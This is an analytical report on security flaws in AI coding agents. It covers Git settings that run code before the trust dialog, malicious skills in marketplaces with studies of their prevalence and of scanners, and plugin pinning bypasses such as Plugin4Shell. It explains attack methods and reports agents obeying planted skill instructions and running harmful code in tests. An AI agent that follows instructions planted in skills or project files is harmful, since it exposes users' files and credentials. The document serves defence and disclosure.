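Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found the problem in Claude Code in 2025. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, by its researcher Nizry, reports that version 2.0.34 stopped checking the project's Git status before the trust dialog but still ran five other Git commands at that stage. Nizry's first ideas for exploiting them failed. But a project could tell Git to verify the signatures on past changes and choose the program that verified them. Anthropic had fixed this by mid-December 2025, in version 2.0.71, along with two of Claude Code's own settings that ran commands too early.

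In June 2026 Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security, another security firm, found that the original fault had returned in Claude Code 2.1.193, and then examined other agents. On 1 September Manifold published eight flaws in seven agents under the name GitSpawn. The table below combines Manifold's results from the day of publication with the vendors' responses reported in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026).

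| Agent | Status on 1 September 2026 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed in 2.1.196 | Closed as a duplicate of a report from the same day |
| Claude Code, cloud review feature | Open in 2.1.252 | Closed as a duplicate of an internal ticket |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 | Published three CVEs |
| Cursor | Fixed | Closed as a duplicate |
| Goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | Acknowledged |
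| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Open in 0.22.3 | Accepted |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Open in 1.0.13 | Closed as a duplicate of a report that xAI had filed as "informative" |
| Hermes | Open in 0.21.0 | None, after six attempts at contact |

Heaton reports that the attacker's program ran before the user had accepted the trust dialog in Claude Code and Hermes, before the user had logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build. Manifold located the fault in "the ordinary plumbing underneath" the agent. The number of duplicate reports suggests that several people had found the same flaws independently, and an attacker presumably could have too, but Heaton found no report of anyone exploiting them.

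OpenAI's three CVEs appeared on the same day. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) carries OpenAI's description of the helper-program flaw, which affects both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex. OpenAI says the attacker's program runs outside Codex's sandbox, without an approval prompt, and can read, change or delete the user's files. The other two flaws affect only the desktop version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) concerns scripts that Git runs at set moments, which Git also calls hooks, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) concerns filters, programs that convert a file's contents as Git handles it. Contestants at the Pwn2Own hacking competition found the filter flaw, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026), so not all three of OpenAI's CVEs are among Manifold's eight flaws. All three fixes were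 available before OpenAI published the details.

### How older code editors met the same problem

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, also used to run Git as soon as a developer opened a folder. Microsoft treated this as a flaw (CVE-2021-43891) and, in version 1.63.1, stopped the editor from running Git commands until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains, which makes several popular editors, fixed the same flaw in version 2021.3.1 (CVE-2022-24346). In March 2022 the researcher Justin Steven published a full account of the problem, listing editors and other programs that ran Git too early. Coding agents, which became popular some years later, had the same flaw.

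Git's maintainers could have removed the danger in Git itself. grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* reports that they told Steven these settings were features and that they had no plans to change them. In October 2022 they added an optional safeguard against a related trick, in which an attacker places a second Git project inside the first. Many commentators recommend turning it on. grith, which sells a security layer for coding agents, tested the safeguard on an ordinary folder with a hostile settings file, and the attacker's program still ran. The program did not run when grith switched off the helper setting in the Git command itself.

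Agent vendors have mostly taken this second approach and disable particular settings each time they call Git. This works only if programmers remember every setting and every place where the agent calls Git. Anthropic's cloud review feature, added after Sonar's findings, did not disable all the settings it needed to, as paddo points out.

A complete list of dangerous settings may not be possible. GitLab, which sells a development platform that includes security tools, found a flaw in a desktop program for developers who work with AI assistants and described it in *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026). The program, also called DeepSeek-Reasonix, blocked four dangerous Git features on every call but did not block filters, although a comment in its source code named them. A project can give a filter any name and assign it to any file, so there is no fixed setting to switch off. The attacker's program ran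 when the developer viewed the changes in a file. Version 2.21.0 fixed the flaw. GitLab says that several widely used agents have similar weaknesses, and that each vendor tends to block only what caused its own last incident.

Microsoft's rule postpones every Git command until the user clicks, so it needs no list of settings to disable. An agent could also disable those settings, which would keep protecting the user after the click, when Microsoft's rule no longer does.

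It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the cloud review flaw. grith found that Claude Code 2.1.263 and later versions switch off the helper setting and Git's hooks, and inferred that Anthropic had released a fix after 2.1.252. That doesn't follow, because the cloud review flaw uses a different setting, which Manifold has not named. paddo tested version 2.1.259 and confirmed only that the startup flaw was gone.

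### Separate bugs or one faulty convention?

Each of these flaws has its own cause and usually a quick fix. In most of them, the agent did something before the trust dialog that it should have done afterwards. One could see them as careless code that vendors have been correcting at a reasonable pace. Check Point and Sonar both thank Anthropic for its cooperation, and users with automatic updates received many of the fixes without doing anything.

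Vendors keep releasing tools that run a project's commands before the user has agreed to trust the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that Codex up to version 0.23.0 loaded a project's settings without asking and ran the commands in them. Cursor fixed a flaw of this type in 2025 (CVE-2025-64109). Five months later, it released a feature that gives the agent a separate copy of the project to work in, which ran a setup command from the project before showing the trust prompt. Adversa AI, whose TrustFall attack concerns what happens after the user accepts that kind of prompt, criticizes Anthropic for issuing three patches in six months without auditing "the underlying convention".

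Cursor and Manifold disagreed about whether the second flaw was a security problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Manifold told Cursor about the flaw on 20 July 2026. Three days later, Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt. It then closed the report as having no security impact, because the user must first open an attacker's project and because Manifold had not shown a way around the trust prompt. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening other people's projects. Manifold's argument is stronger, partly because Cursor changed the behaviour it said was harmless. The setup command also ran outside the sandbox even when the user had switched the sandbox on, and Manifold said in August that it still did.

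Even a perfectly timed trust dialog does not fully solve the problem. Datadog Security Labs tested what a project could do after the user had accepted the dialog but before the first prompt. Claude Code let the project's settings change where the computer looks for programs, so when the agent tried to run Git, it ran a substitute from the project folder. The substitute could pass each request on to the real Git, so the session would look normal. This required no hook and no decision by the model. Because the user had already given permission, it did not count as a fault under the vendor's rules.

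Codex has a stronger check for hooks. Since version 0.129.0, it has recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed it, with an exception for managed settings. But the fingerprint does not cover any script that the hook runs, so an attacker could change the script without changing the fingerprint. Datadog avoided the check by using a project's MCP server instead of a hook.

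These results favour the second explanation. The flaws are real bugs, but they recur because a project is allowed to configure the tool that is supposed to inspect it. Every new feature that reads a project's files, or calls another program that does, is another chance to make the same mistake.

Donenfeld and Vanunu accept that shared project settings make sense for a team, and Visual Studio Code kept them for this reason. Attackers adapted by posing as recruiters, according to Microsoft. They persuaded developers to trust a malicious project, and the editor then ran the project's commands as designed.

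A narrower convention would keep most of the benefit. A project could still supply written guidance and forbid actions, but the user or an administrator would have to approve each setting that names a program to run, a network address to contact or a permission to grant before it took effect. Teams would need an extra approval whenever such a setting changed. Vendors would also have to decide what counts as naming a program, which is difficult because, as Datadog warns, any program can treat some environment variable as an instruction to run code.

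## How common are malicious skills, and how well do they work?

An attacker can put malicious content in a skill's written instructions, its scripts or both. Users install skills deliberately, usually from marketplaces where anyone can publish, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw in how the agent starts up.

### Where harm can sit in a skill

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks using the three stages in which an agent loads a skill. At startup, the agent reads a short description at the top of the skill's main file, SKILL.md. When a request matches the description, the agent reads the written instructions, and it runs a script when the instructions call for one.

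A false description can get a skill chosen for tasks it shouldn't handle, or pass it off as a well-known company's product. Malicious instructions are a prompt injection that the user has installed. A malicious script is ordinary malware that runs with the user's privileges once the agent starts it.

An attacker can also split the harm so that each part looks innocent. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions include a mandatory backup step. The backup script sends the finished presentation to a stranger's server. A reviewer has to read both the instruction and the script to see the problem, because backups are good practice and many legitimate scripts upload files. (The server's address contains the name of SkillJect, a research project on skill attacks, so this example may have begun as an experiment.)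 The design fault is that a skill for editing slides can send files anywhere. An agent could fix this by limiting each skill to the network addresses its user has approved.

### Screening 98,380 skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for skills that were deliberately malicious, not just risky. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two community marketplaces that list skills from public GitHub projects without vetting them.

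The researchers first searched the text and scripts for 14 warning signs, such as code that reads stored passwords or downloads and runs another program. A language model also checked the instructions for manipulation that a simple search would miss. This left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one several times, for up to a minute, in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords, and recorded which files it opened and which servers it contacted. 762 candidates did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, counting a skill only when both thought it was at least probably malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools that handle sensitive material, such as password managers. The marketplaces later removed all 157 malicious skills.

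The study counted 632 "vulnerabilities" in the confirmed malicious skills, meaning individual uses of an attack technique rather than accidental flaws. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in scripts. An attacker has little need to write a program if the agent will follow written instructions to download one. Liu and colleagues compare the expertise required to that needed to write a phishing email.

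Most of the vulnerabilities in SKILL.md were conventional techniques, such as downloading a program, that the attacker had written into the document. SKILL.md contained 84.2% of the 632 vulnerabilities, or 532, but only 209 of the 632 belonged to the categories for manipulating the model through hidden instructions, overridden safety rules and similar tricks. That leaves at least 323 conventional ones in SKILL.md. Scanners that check only script files would still miss them.

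One publisher also supplied 85 of the 157 skills, all from a single template that impersonated different brands. These skills contained 370 of the vulnerabilities. Even if all 370 were in written instructions, at least 162 of the remaining 262 (62%) were too. Without that publisher, most of the vulnerabilities would therefore still be in written instructions, though perhaps by a smaller majority.

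### What the base rate can show

Of the 98,380 skills, 157 were confirmed malicious, which is 0.16%, or about one in 630. This is good evidence that confirmed malicious skills were rare in those two marketplaces in January 2026. The true rate is probably higher, because the tests would have missed a skill that waited longer than a minute to act or detected that it was in a container.

The study may have missed many malicious skills. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the rejected candidates by hand and classed 93.2% of that sample as containing harmful code that had not been triggered. If that held for all the rejected candidates, about 4,000 skills, or 4% of the total, would be malicious. That estimate is hard to reconcile with their description of most of the suspicious but unconfirmed skills as legitimate, so the true rate is probably well below 4%.

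Later studies found higher rates. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample from SkillsMP, and Zhao and colleagues scanned ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent.

| Marketplace | Snapshot | Skills screened | Confirmed malicious | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skills.rest and SkillsMP | January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Liu and colleagues |
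| SkillsMP | February 2026 | 17,022 | 83 | 0.49% | Chen and colleagues |
| ClawHub | April 2026 | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | Zhao and colleagues |

ClawHub's rate was far higher in February, when attackers flooded it with fake productivity skills. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious packages, roughly 20% of all listings at the time. In April, two publishers still accounted for 88% of the malicious skills there. The rate therefore depends heavily on whether a few prolific attackers have recently uploaded skills and whether the marketplace has removed them.

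These figures count every skill equally, whether it has no downloads or 100,000 users, so they don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious one. That risk might be much lower than 0.16% for someone who installs only a few well-known skills, and it is higher for someone who searches for a popular brand and picks an impostor.

### Do agents obey hostile skills?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested agents that already had a malicious skill. They took 471 commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate attackers, and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required step before any other work. The researchers then asked the agent to build a simple web app, told it to review the available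 skills first, and approved all its actions in advance.

Gemini CLI complied in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent, in 71.6% to 74.0%. The ranges reflect two ways of scoring the same runs. Which model had written the description made little difference. The agents explicitly recognised an attack in only 2% of all runs. When an attack failed, the agent had usually overlooked the step or moved on to the web app without it. In about a tenth of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent skipped the step because it was irrelevant to the task, which is a useful defence that doesn't depend on recognising malice.

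These percentages count a run as a success if the agent wrote that it would run the command. The researchers could confirm that the command ran in only one of 5,629 runs, which they blame on a two-minute time limit and a restrictive test environment. That is plausible, but the results still don't show how often the attacks would have done damage. The Qwen Code figure is also less certain because the three language models that judged the transcripts disagreed, putting its rate at 22%, 72% and 95%. A person who reviewed a sample of the disputed runs arrived at 71% overall, which supports the reported range.

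Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on the risk because the attack was simple. That claim is hard to accept because the task directed the agent to the skills and nobody had to approve anything.

### Harm hidden in the examples

Skills often include sample code for the model to copy. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) hid harmful code in these samples and in configuration templates, so the skills needed no suspicious instructions. They used a model to expand 81 handmade skills into a set of 1,070. For each skill, they gave eight pairings of agent and model a routine task that required it, and recorded whether the agent refused, wrote the harmful code or ran it.

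| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it | Technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
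| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The percentages are shares of all 1,070 tests, including those that crashed, so they understate how often two of the pairings ran the harmful code. Among the tests that finished, Codex ran it in about 10%, and OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 in about 72%. Codex may therefore appear safer than the other agents only because some of its tests crashed.

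OpenHands is an open-source agent that, in this experiment, relied almost entirely on the model to refuse malicious skills. Moving GLM-4.7 from Claude Code to OpenHands raised its execution rate elevenfold. Qu and colleagues conclude that a well-trained model makes the surrounding program's defences nearly redundant, since Sonnet 4.6 ran only five skills in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code. But Sonnet's execution rate also rose more than fourfold. In many cases it presumably wrote the harmful code in both agents but ran it only in OpenHands, a difference that would matter a great deal to a user.

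As a comparison, the researchers tested 1,070 skills that stated the harmful order openly on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and none worked. Orders of roughly this kind succeeded about 96% of the time in the Gemini CLI test, although that test counted intentions as successes and used a different model. The two studies are compatible, but a single success rate for "malicious skills" is meaningless because the rate depends on the agent, the model, the wording and the definition of success.

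Only one of the 1,070 skills got all three models in Claude Code to run its harmful code. It was among the shortest, and it changed the address from which the computer downloads software packages. Legitimate setup instructions often do the same, so little marked the change as malicious. The design is at fault for letting an agent redirect every later installation as a side effect of a small task. Vendors could require separate approval for such a change or let administrators lock the list of permitted addresses.

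The researchers reported one security problem in each of the four agents. The vendors confirmed all four and fixed two. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions to execute, without a dedicated permission prompt. After OpenHands added a warning to the model that material from a project is untrusted, the three attacks that had worked failed. Three attacks are a small sample, though, and similar markers gave little protection in the earlier benchmark of malicious GitHub issues.

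### Careless skills leak passwords too

A skill can do harm without a malicious author. In a sample of 17,022 skills, Chen and colleagues found 520 that exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys for online services. The exposure was careless in 437 of the 520 and malicious in the other 83.

Debug messages caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Programmers often print a script's internal values while debugging and forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program that output might stay on the programmer's screen, but a coding agent passes it to the model, so a printed key becomes part of the conversation. An attacker could later extract the key through prompt injection, and Claude Code would also save it in the unencrypted transcript. The agent's program could prevent most of this by masking anything that looks like a key before the model receives the output.

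Another 107 skills contained a working key in their own files. The researchers found that more than 50 independent copies still contained keys deleted from the original project, so the owner has to cancel an exposed key with the service that issued it.

For 76.3% of the affected skills, the researchers could identify the leak only by reading the instructions and the code together. The need to read both together is also the main difficulty for scanners.

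### How scanners work, and what they miss

The simplest scanners search a skill for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a file. Antivirus services compare its files with known malware. Newer scanners use a language model to read the whole skill and check whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from real marketplaces and generated 3,214 with a language model, keeping only those whose malicious behaviour appeared when an agent ran them in isolation. (For prompt injections, they also kept those that the agent recognised and refused.) The harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub. Several of the scanners come from companies that sell security or monitoring products, including Cisco, Snyk and Sentry.

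| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Patterns and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with language model | Patterns and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, patterns only | Patterns | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk | Patterns | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal (Google) | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

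The scanners that catch most attacks flag many legitimate skills, which also install programs, run commands and require keys. Scanners that flag only unmistakable signs of an attack can miss attacks written in plain English. Tencent's scanner caught 99% of attacks in code but only 75% of prompt injections.

A vendor can make a scanner look much better by choosing the test. On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, because most of them delivered conventional malware that antivirus engines recognise. But two accounts had published 81% of those skills, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a scanner will catch the next attacker, who may use different methods.

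Zhao and colleagues' scanner instead uses a language model to translate each written instruction into a line of simplified code, using a short list of operations such as "read a file" or "send data". The scanner combines these lines with the skill's scripts in one map of how information moves. It then tracks where each piece of data came from, how sensitive it is and what it can be used to do. Fixed rules raise an alarm if, for instance, a private file is sent to an outside address. In the presentation example, the map connects the "backup" instruction to the upload in the script.

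In tests on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills with five language models, the new scanner caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious skills, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. Tencent's scanner caught 84.3%, with 82.0% of alarms correct. With Sonnet 4.6 the two were almost equally accurate, at 88.9% and 88.5%, so the new scanner's main advantage is depending less on the choice of model. It also used about a quarter as much model text, which makes it cheaper to run. Its translation step was right for 92.5% to 94.5% of individual instructions, so the translation of a long skill will often contain at least one error.

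### Why a low base rate makes false alarms costly

In tests where half the skills are malicious, 80% of a scanner's alarms are correct. That figure may not hold in a real marketplace, where the share of correct alarms depends on the base rate of malicious skills (*b*), the share of malicious skills caught (*r*), and the share of harmless skills flagged (*f*).

Share of alarms that are correct = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

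Suppose a marketplace runs Sentry's full scanner on 100,000 skills, and 0.16% of them are malicious.

- There are 160 malicious skills, and the scanner catches 98.4% of them, or about 157.
- There are 99,840 harmless skills, and the scanner flags 23.4% of them, or about 23,400.
- About 157 of some 23,550 alarms are correct, which is 0.7%, or one in 150.

At five minutes each, clearing all the false alarms would take a reviewer nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A marketplace that instead blocked every flagged skill would lose almost a quarter of its harmless ones. A developer who sees 149 false warnings for each real one will probably stop reading them. The scanner would have to flag only 0.16% of harmless skills, while catching just as many attacks, for half of its alarms to be correct.

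VirusTotal does better on this measure, with about one in four alarms correct, but it would miss 125 of the 160 malicious skills. The share of correct alarms depends as much on how common malicious skills are as on the scanner. When malicious skills flooded ClawHub in February and made up about 20% of all skills there, roughly half of the Sentry scanner's alarms would have been correct.

The calculation probably overstates false alarms on ordinary skills, because popular skills tend to do more and so give a scanner more to flag. The program-analysis scanner flagged about 24% of the harmless skills in its benchmark, but at most 2.8% of those on ClawHub. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on all of ClawHub, it raised 2,473 alarms. They confirmed 627 of these, or about a quarter, where the benchmark figures would have predicted 4%. At a base rate of 0.16%, even a 2.8% false-alarm rate would leave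 only about one correct alarm in 20.

Other large scans have had the same problem. Liu and colleagues calculate that at most 1.1% of the alarms Cisco's pattern-based scanner raised on the skills they studied were correct. The scanner wrongly flagged example passwords in test files as real leaks and routine clean-up commands as sabotage. *SkillsMetric* (2026) describes a scan of the written instructions in 138,133 skills. The scan flagged only 1.75% of the skills, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools.

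Scanning is still useful for deciding what to examine next. A quick scan can pick out a few thousand skills, isolated test runs can narrow these to a few hundred, and people can review those, as both large marketplace studies did. The result applies only to the version scanned, since a publisher can change a skill afterwards. Once a malicious skill is confirmed, marketplaces can also check the same publisher's other skills and search for copies of the same text. On ClawHub in April, one confirmed skill from each of the two busiest publishers would have led reviewers to 552 of the 627, but not to an attacker who had published only one.

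## What happens when a plugin changes after it has been reviewed?

A plugin's author can publish a new version the day after a review, and Claude Code and Codex install plugin updates in the background by default. According to Red Hat (2026), which sells software to businesses, a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on its main branch at that moment, unless someone has pinned the plugin to a specific version. Red Hat adds that the plugin's parts can call other scripts and servers, although the user agreed only to an installation.

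### Who can change a plugin

In the simplest case, the author is hostile from the start and waits before adding anything harmful. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, found attackers doing this on skills.sh, Vercel's skill marketplace. They copied existing skills under similar names, left them harmless until many people had installed them, and then added instructions to steal passwords and cloud keys. One family of skills was installed more than 1.7 million times, though the number of people who installed them may be smaller. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one has to delete it by hand.

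An attacker can also steal an honest author's account. In January 2026 the maintainers of Plone, a program for running websites, reported on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, that someone had apparently taken over a contributor's GitHub account. The attacker tried to put malicious code into five of the project's repositories (online folders that hold a project and its history) and reached the main branch of one with a change that carried a false date. In November 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts to plant a program that steals secrets, and it ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to figures from the security software company Aikido Security in The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). The attacker wanted the secrets on automated test servers, but the same access would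 be enough to change a plugin.

An attacker can sometimes replace a reviewed plugin without stealing anything. When an author changes their GitHub username, the old name becomes available, but marketplace entries may still point to it. Anyone who registers the old name can create a repository with the same name as the original, and agents will download from that. According to Security Affairs, GitHub prevents others from reusing a username and repository name together if the repository had been copied more than 100 times when its owner changed usernames, but less popular repositories don't have this protection.

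CraftedSignal (2026), a security feed, summarises a study of 238,180 skills that found 121 exposed to this kind of takeover. Those 121 depended on seven repositories, so an attacker who claimed one could have changed about 17 skills on average.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* gives much higher figures. AIR, a security firm that sells its own plugin marketplace, says that takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. AIR doesn't explain in its summary how it made either count, or whether it took over the skills itself or found that others had. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes the work both as a demonstration and as a discovery. If AIR discovered the takeovers, that would mean criminals had controlled hundreds of skills in active use. The figures average about 145 agents per skill, so most of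 the skills were probably obscure, and many may have been too small for GitHub's rule to protect.

### AIR's test on 26,000 agents

In June 2026 AIR published a test of how far a hostile skill could spread. Its researchers wrote a skill that offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026), which reconstructs the test from public records, reports that the researchers said the preparation took less than an hour. AIR submitted the skill to a collection with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and the maintainers accepted it. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

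The skill contained nothing malicious. It told the agent to follow the setup instructions on a documentation page at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*, a German account of the test, explains that the link at first led to the real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into skills.sh, examined the package but not the linked page, so they passed the skill. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. The new page could have told agents to download and run a program, but AIR used it only to collect users' email addresses.

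The design fault is that the agent treats a web page as part of a reviewed skill, although the page's owner can change it at any time. A marketplace could require authors to put setup instructions inside the package, where reviewers would see them. An agent could also ask the user before following a web page's instructions to install anything.

AIR says the skill reached more than 26,000 agents. The Hacker News (2026) warns that AIR is the only source for this number, and that AIR was launching a marketplace, which it promoted at the end of the article that gave the figure. Presumably AIR counted the addresses it received, which would also explain how it knew that some belonged to company accounts. If so, the figure measures agents that followed the page's instructions, which is more informative than a count of downloads, but it could still include the same person several times.

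The people in this test had not agreed to take part. AIR misled the collection's maintainers and collected email addresses from strangers, some of them at work. In AIR's favour, it took nothing more sensitive, and a test on volunteers could not have shown how quickly a stranger's skill spreads. But AIR could have tested the scanners without publishing the skill, and counted visits to its page without collecting anyone's address.

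AIR's clean-up is harder to defend. Help Net Security refers to the skill's removal, but Hoppe found the file was still in the public collection on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. If AIR gives up the web address the skill relies on, whoever registers it next can send instructions to every agent that still uses the skill.

### Pinning a plugin to one version

The usual defence against unwanted changes is commit pinning, which fixes a plugin to one reviewed version by recording that version's cryptographic fingerprint. Git identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a 40-character fingerprint calculated from its contents. Any change to a file produces a different fingerprint.

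Suppose a marketplace reviews a plugin that tidies spreadsheets. The reviewed commit has a fingerprint beginning 3f9a, and the marketplace records the whole fingerprint in its catalogue. A week later the plugin's author adds a line that sends every spreadsheet to a stranger, which creates a new commit with a fingerprint beginning c41d. An agent that installs the plugin from the catalogue should still get 3f9a, unless the marketplace reviews the new version and updates the fingerprint in its catalogue. Giving the new commit a false date, as in the Plone attack, wouldn't help the author, because Git includes the date when it calculates the fingerprint.

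Pinning would not have stopped AIR's test, because the skill itself never changed.

### The missing check behind Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in pinning itself, which it named Plugin4Shell. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but did not check which commit they had received. In the spreadsheet example, an agent could request 3f9a, receive c41d and report that it had installed 3f9a.

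The mix-up is possible because Git lets people refer to versions by name as well as by fingerprint. A branch is a named line of work in a project, and its name can look exactly like a fingerprint. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that when a name could mean either a branch or a commit, Git uses the branch. Whoever controls the plugin's repository can therefore substitute other code by giving a branch a misleading name. Gemini CLI had a variant of this problem, in which a branch name interfered with a later step.

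Constantin describes the fix as a single line. After the download, the agent compares the fingerprint of the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ.

GitHub blocks the method by refusing any branch name that looks like a full fingerprint, but Bitbucket and servers that companies run themselves allow such names. A marketplace could guard against the method by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR objects that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not stop Gemini CLI's variant.

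AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because plugins update automatically, without any action by the user. When a marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, Claude Code and Codex download the plugin again in the background, and the faulty step runs again. An attacker could submit a harmless update, wait for the marketplace to approve it, and then deliver different code to people who had installed the plugin months earlier.

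Automatic updates are still worth having for the agent itself, since most users would get the fix for this flaw that way. The case for them is weaker with plugins, because the vendor may know nothing about a plugin's author.

AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents. That is the number of people who used the faulty software, and far fewer would have had a plugin whose repository an attacker controlled on a host that allowed the attack. AIR also says its earlier research and Plugin4Shell together prove the attack "end to end". It built working attacks on all four agents, but its 26,000-agent test changed a web page and did not need to bypass a pin.

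### How the vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. The table combines AIR's account with checks of the vendors' public pages reported in Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026).

| Agent | Fixed version | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its public changelog, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
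| GitHub Copilot | None found by 27 September | GitHub said its platform blocks the misleading names |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

Anthropic was the fastest vendor to act but disclosed the least about the flaw, which none of the nine release notes for version 2.1.179 mentions. Companies that read release notes to decide when to update therefore had no reason to hurry. Staying silent made sense while other vendors were still working on their fixes, but it protected no one after AIR had published the details. According to Digital Matters, no vendor had issued an advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier many companies rely on to find vulnerable software.

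GitHub's reply is true of plugins hosted on its own site. According to ilsoftware.it, the researchers object that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. This objection seems decisive, because GitHub's documentation says that later changes to a branch do not affect a pinned installation, and Copilot cannot guarantee that if it relies on another company's server to refuse certain names.

Google moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to its newer agent, Antigravity, in June, and recommends that remaining users switch too. Existing copies of Gemini CLI will stay vulnerable, even if the law imposes a duty to supply updates. Help Net Security says Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that this attack exploits, so it needs some other way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

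Little seems to have changed since September. Digital Matters found no sign in Copilot's changelog of a check on the downloaded commit, but it published its results on 6 October, and Microsoft may have added a check since.

### What a marketplace can guarantee, and what only the agent can check

A marketplace can review each new version before updating the pinned version, and it can keep checking plugins after publication. ClawHub scans every new skill with VirusTotal and rescans all active skills daily, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, calls the scanning "one layer" of defence. Daily scans would help against authors who turn hostile later if the scanner recognises the change, but they would not reliably catch a change to a web page outside the package.

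A marketplace cannot check the code that arrives on a user's computer. Only the agent can compare that code with the pin, and ideally it would do so every time it loads the plugin, because another program may have altered the files since installation. samy-blog proposes a scheme called Seal, which records a fingerprint of every file when the user reviews a plugin. The agent recalculates the fingerprints before loading the plugin and, if anything has changed, warns the user or blocks the plugin.

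Seal stores its list of fingerprints in the project folder so a whole team can share it. The list protects the team from later changes to a plugin, but a stranger's project could include both a malicious plugin and a matching list. The agent needs to get the fingerprints from somewhere the plugin's author cannot edit, such as the marketplace or an administrator's managed settings.

AIR argues that no marketplace can fully close the Plugin4Shell flaw, which is true of marketplaces that only link to other people's repositories. But a marketplace could keep its own copy of each reviewed plugin and have agents download that copy, so the original author could not change what they download by renaming a branch. Users would then depend on the marketplace to protect its copies, and the agent should still check the fingerprint.

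### What older package registries do

npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, already store the packages themselves. Neither lets a publisher replace a file in a version that is already out. npm's installer can also record each package's fingerprint in a lock file, and it refuses a later download that doesn't match. This is the check that the four coding agents left out, and it was routine in package installers well before these agents existed.

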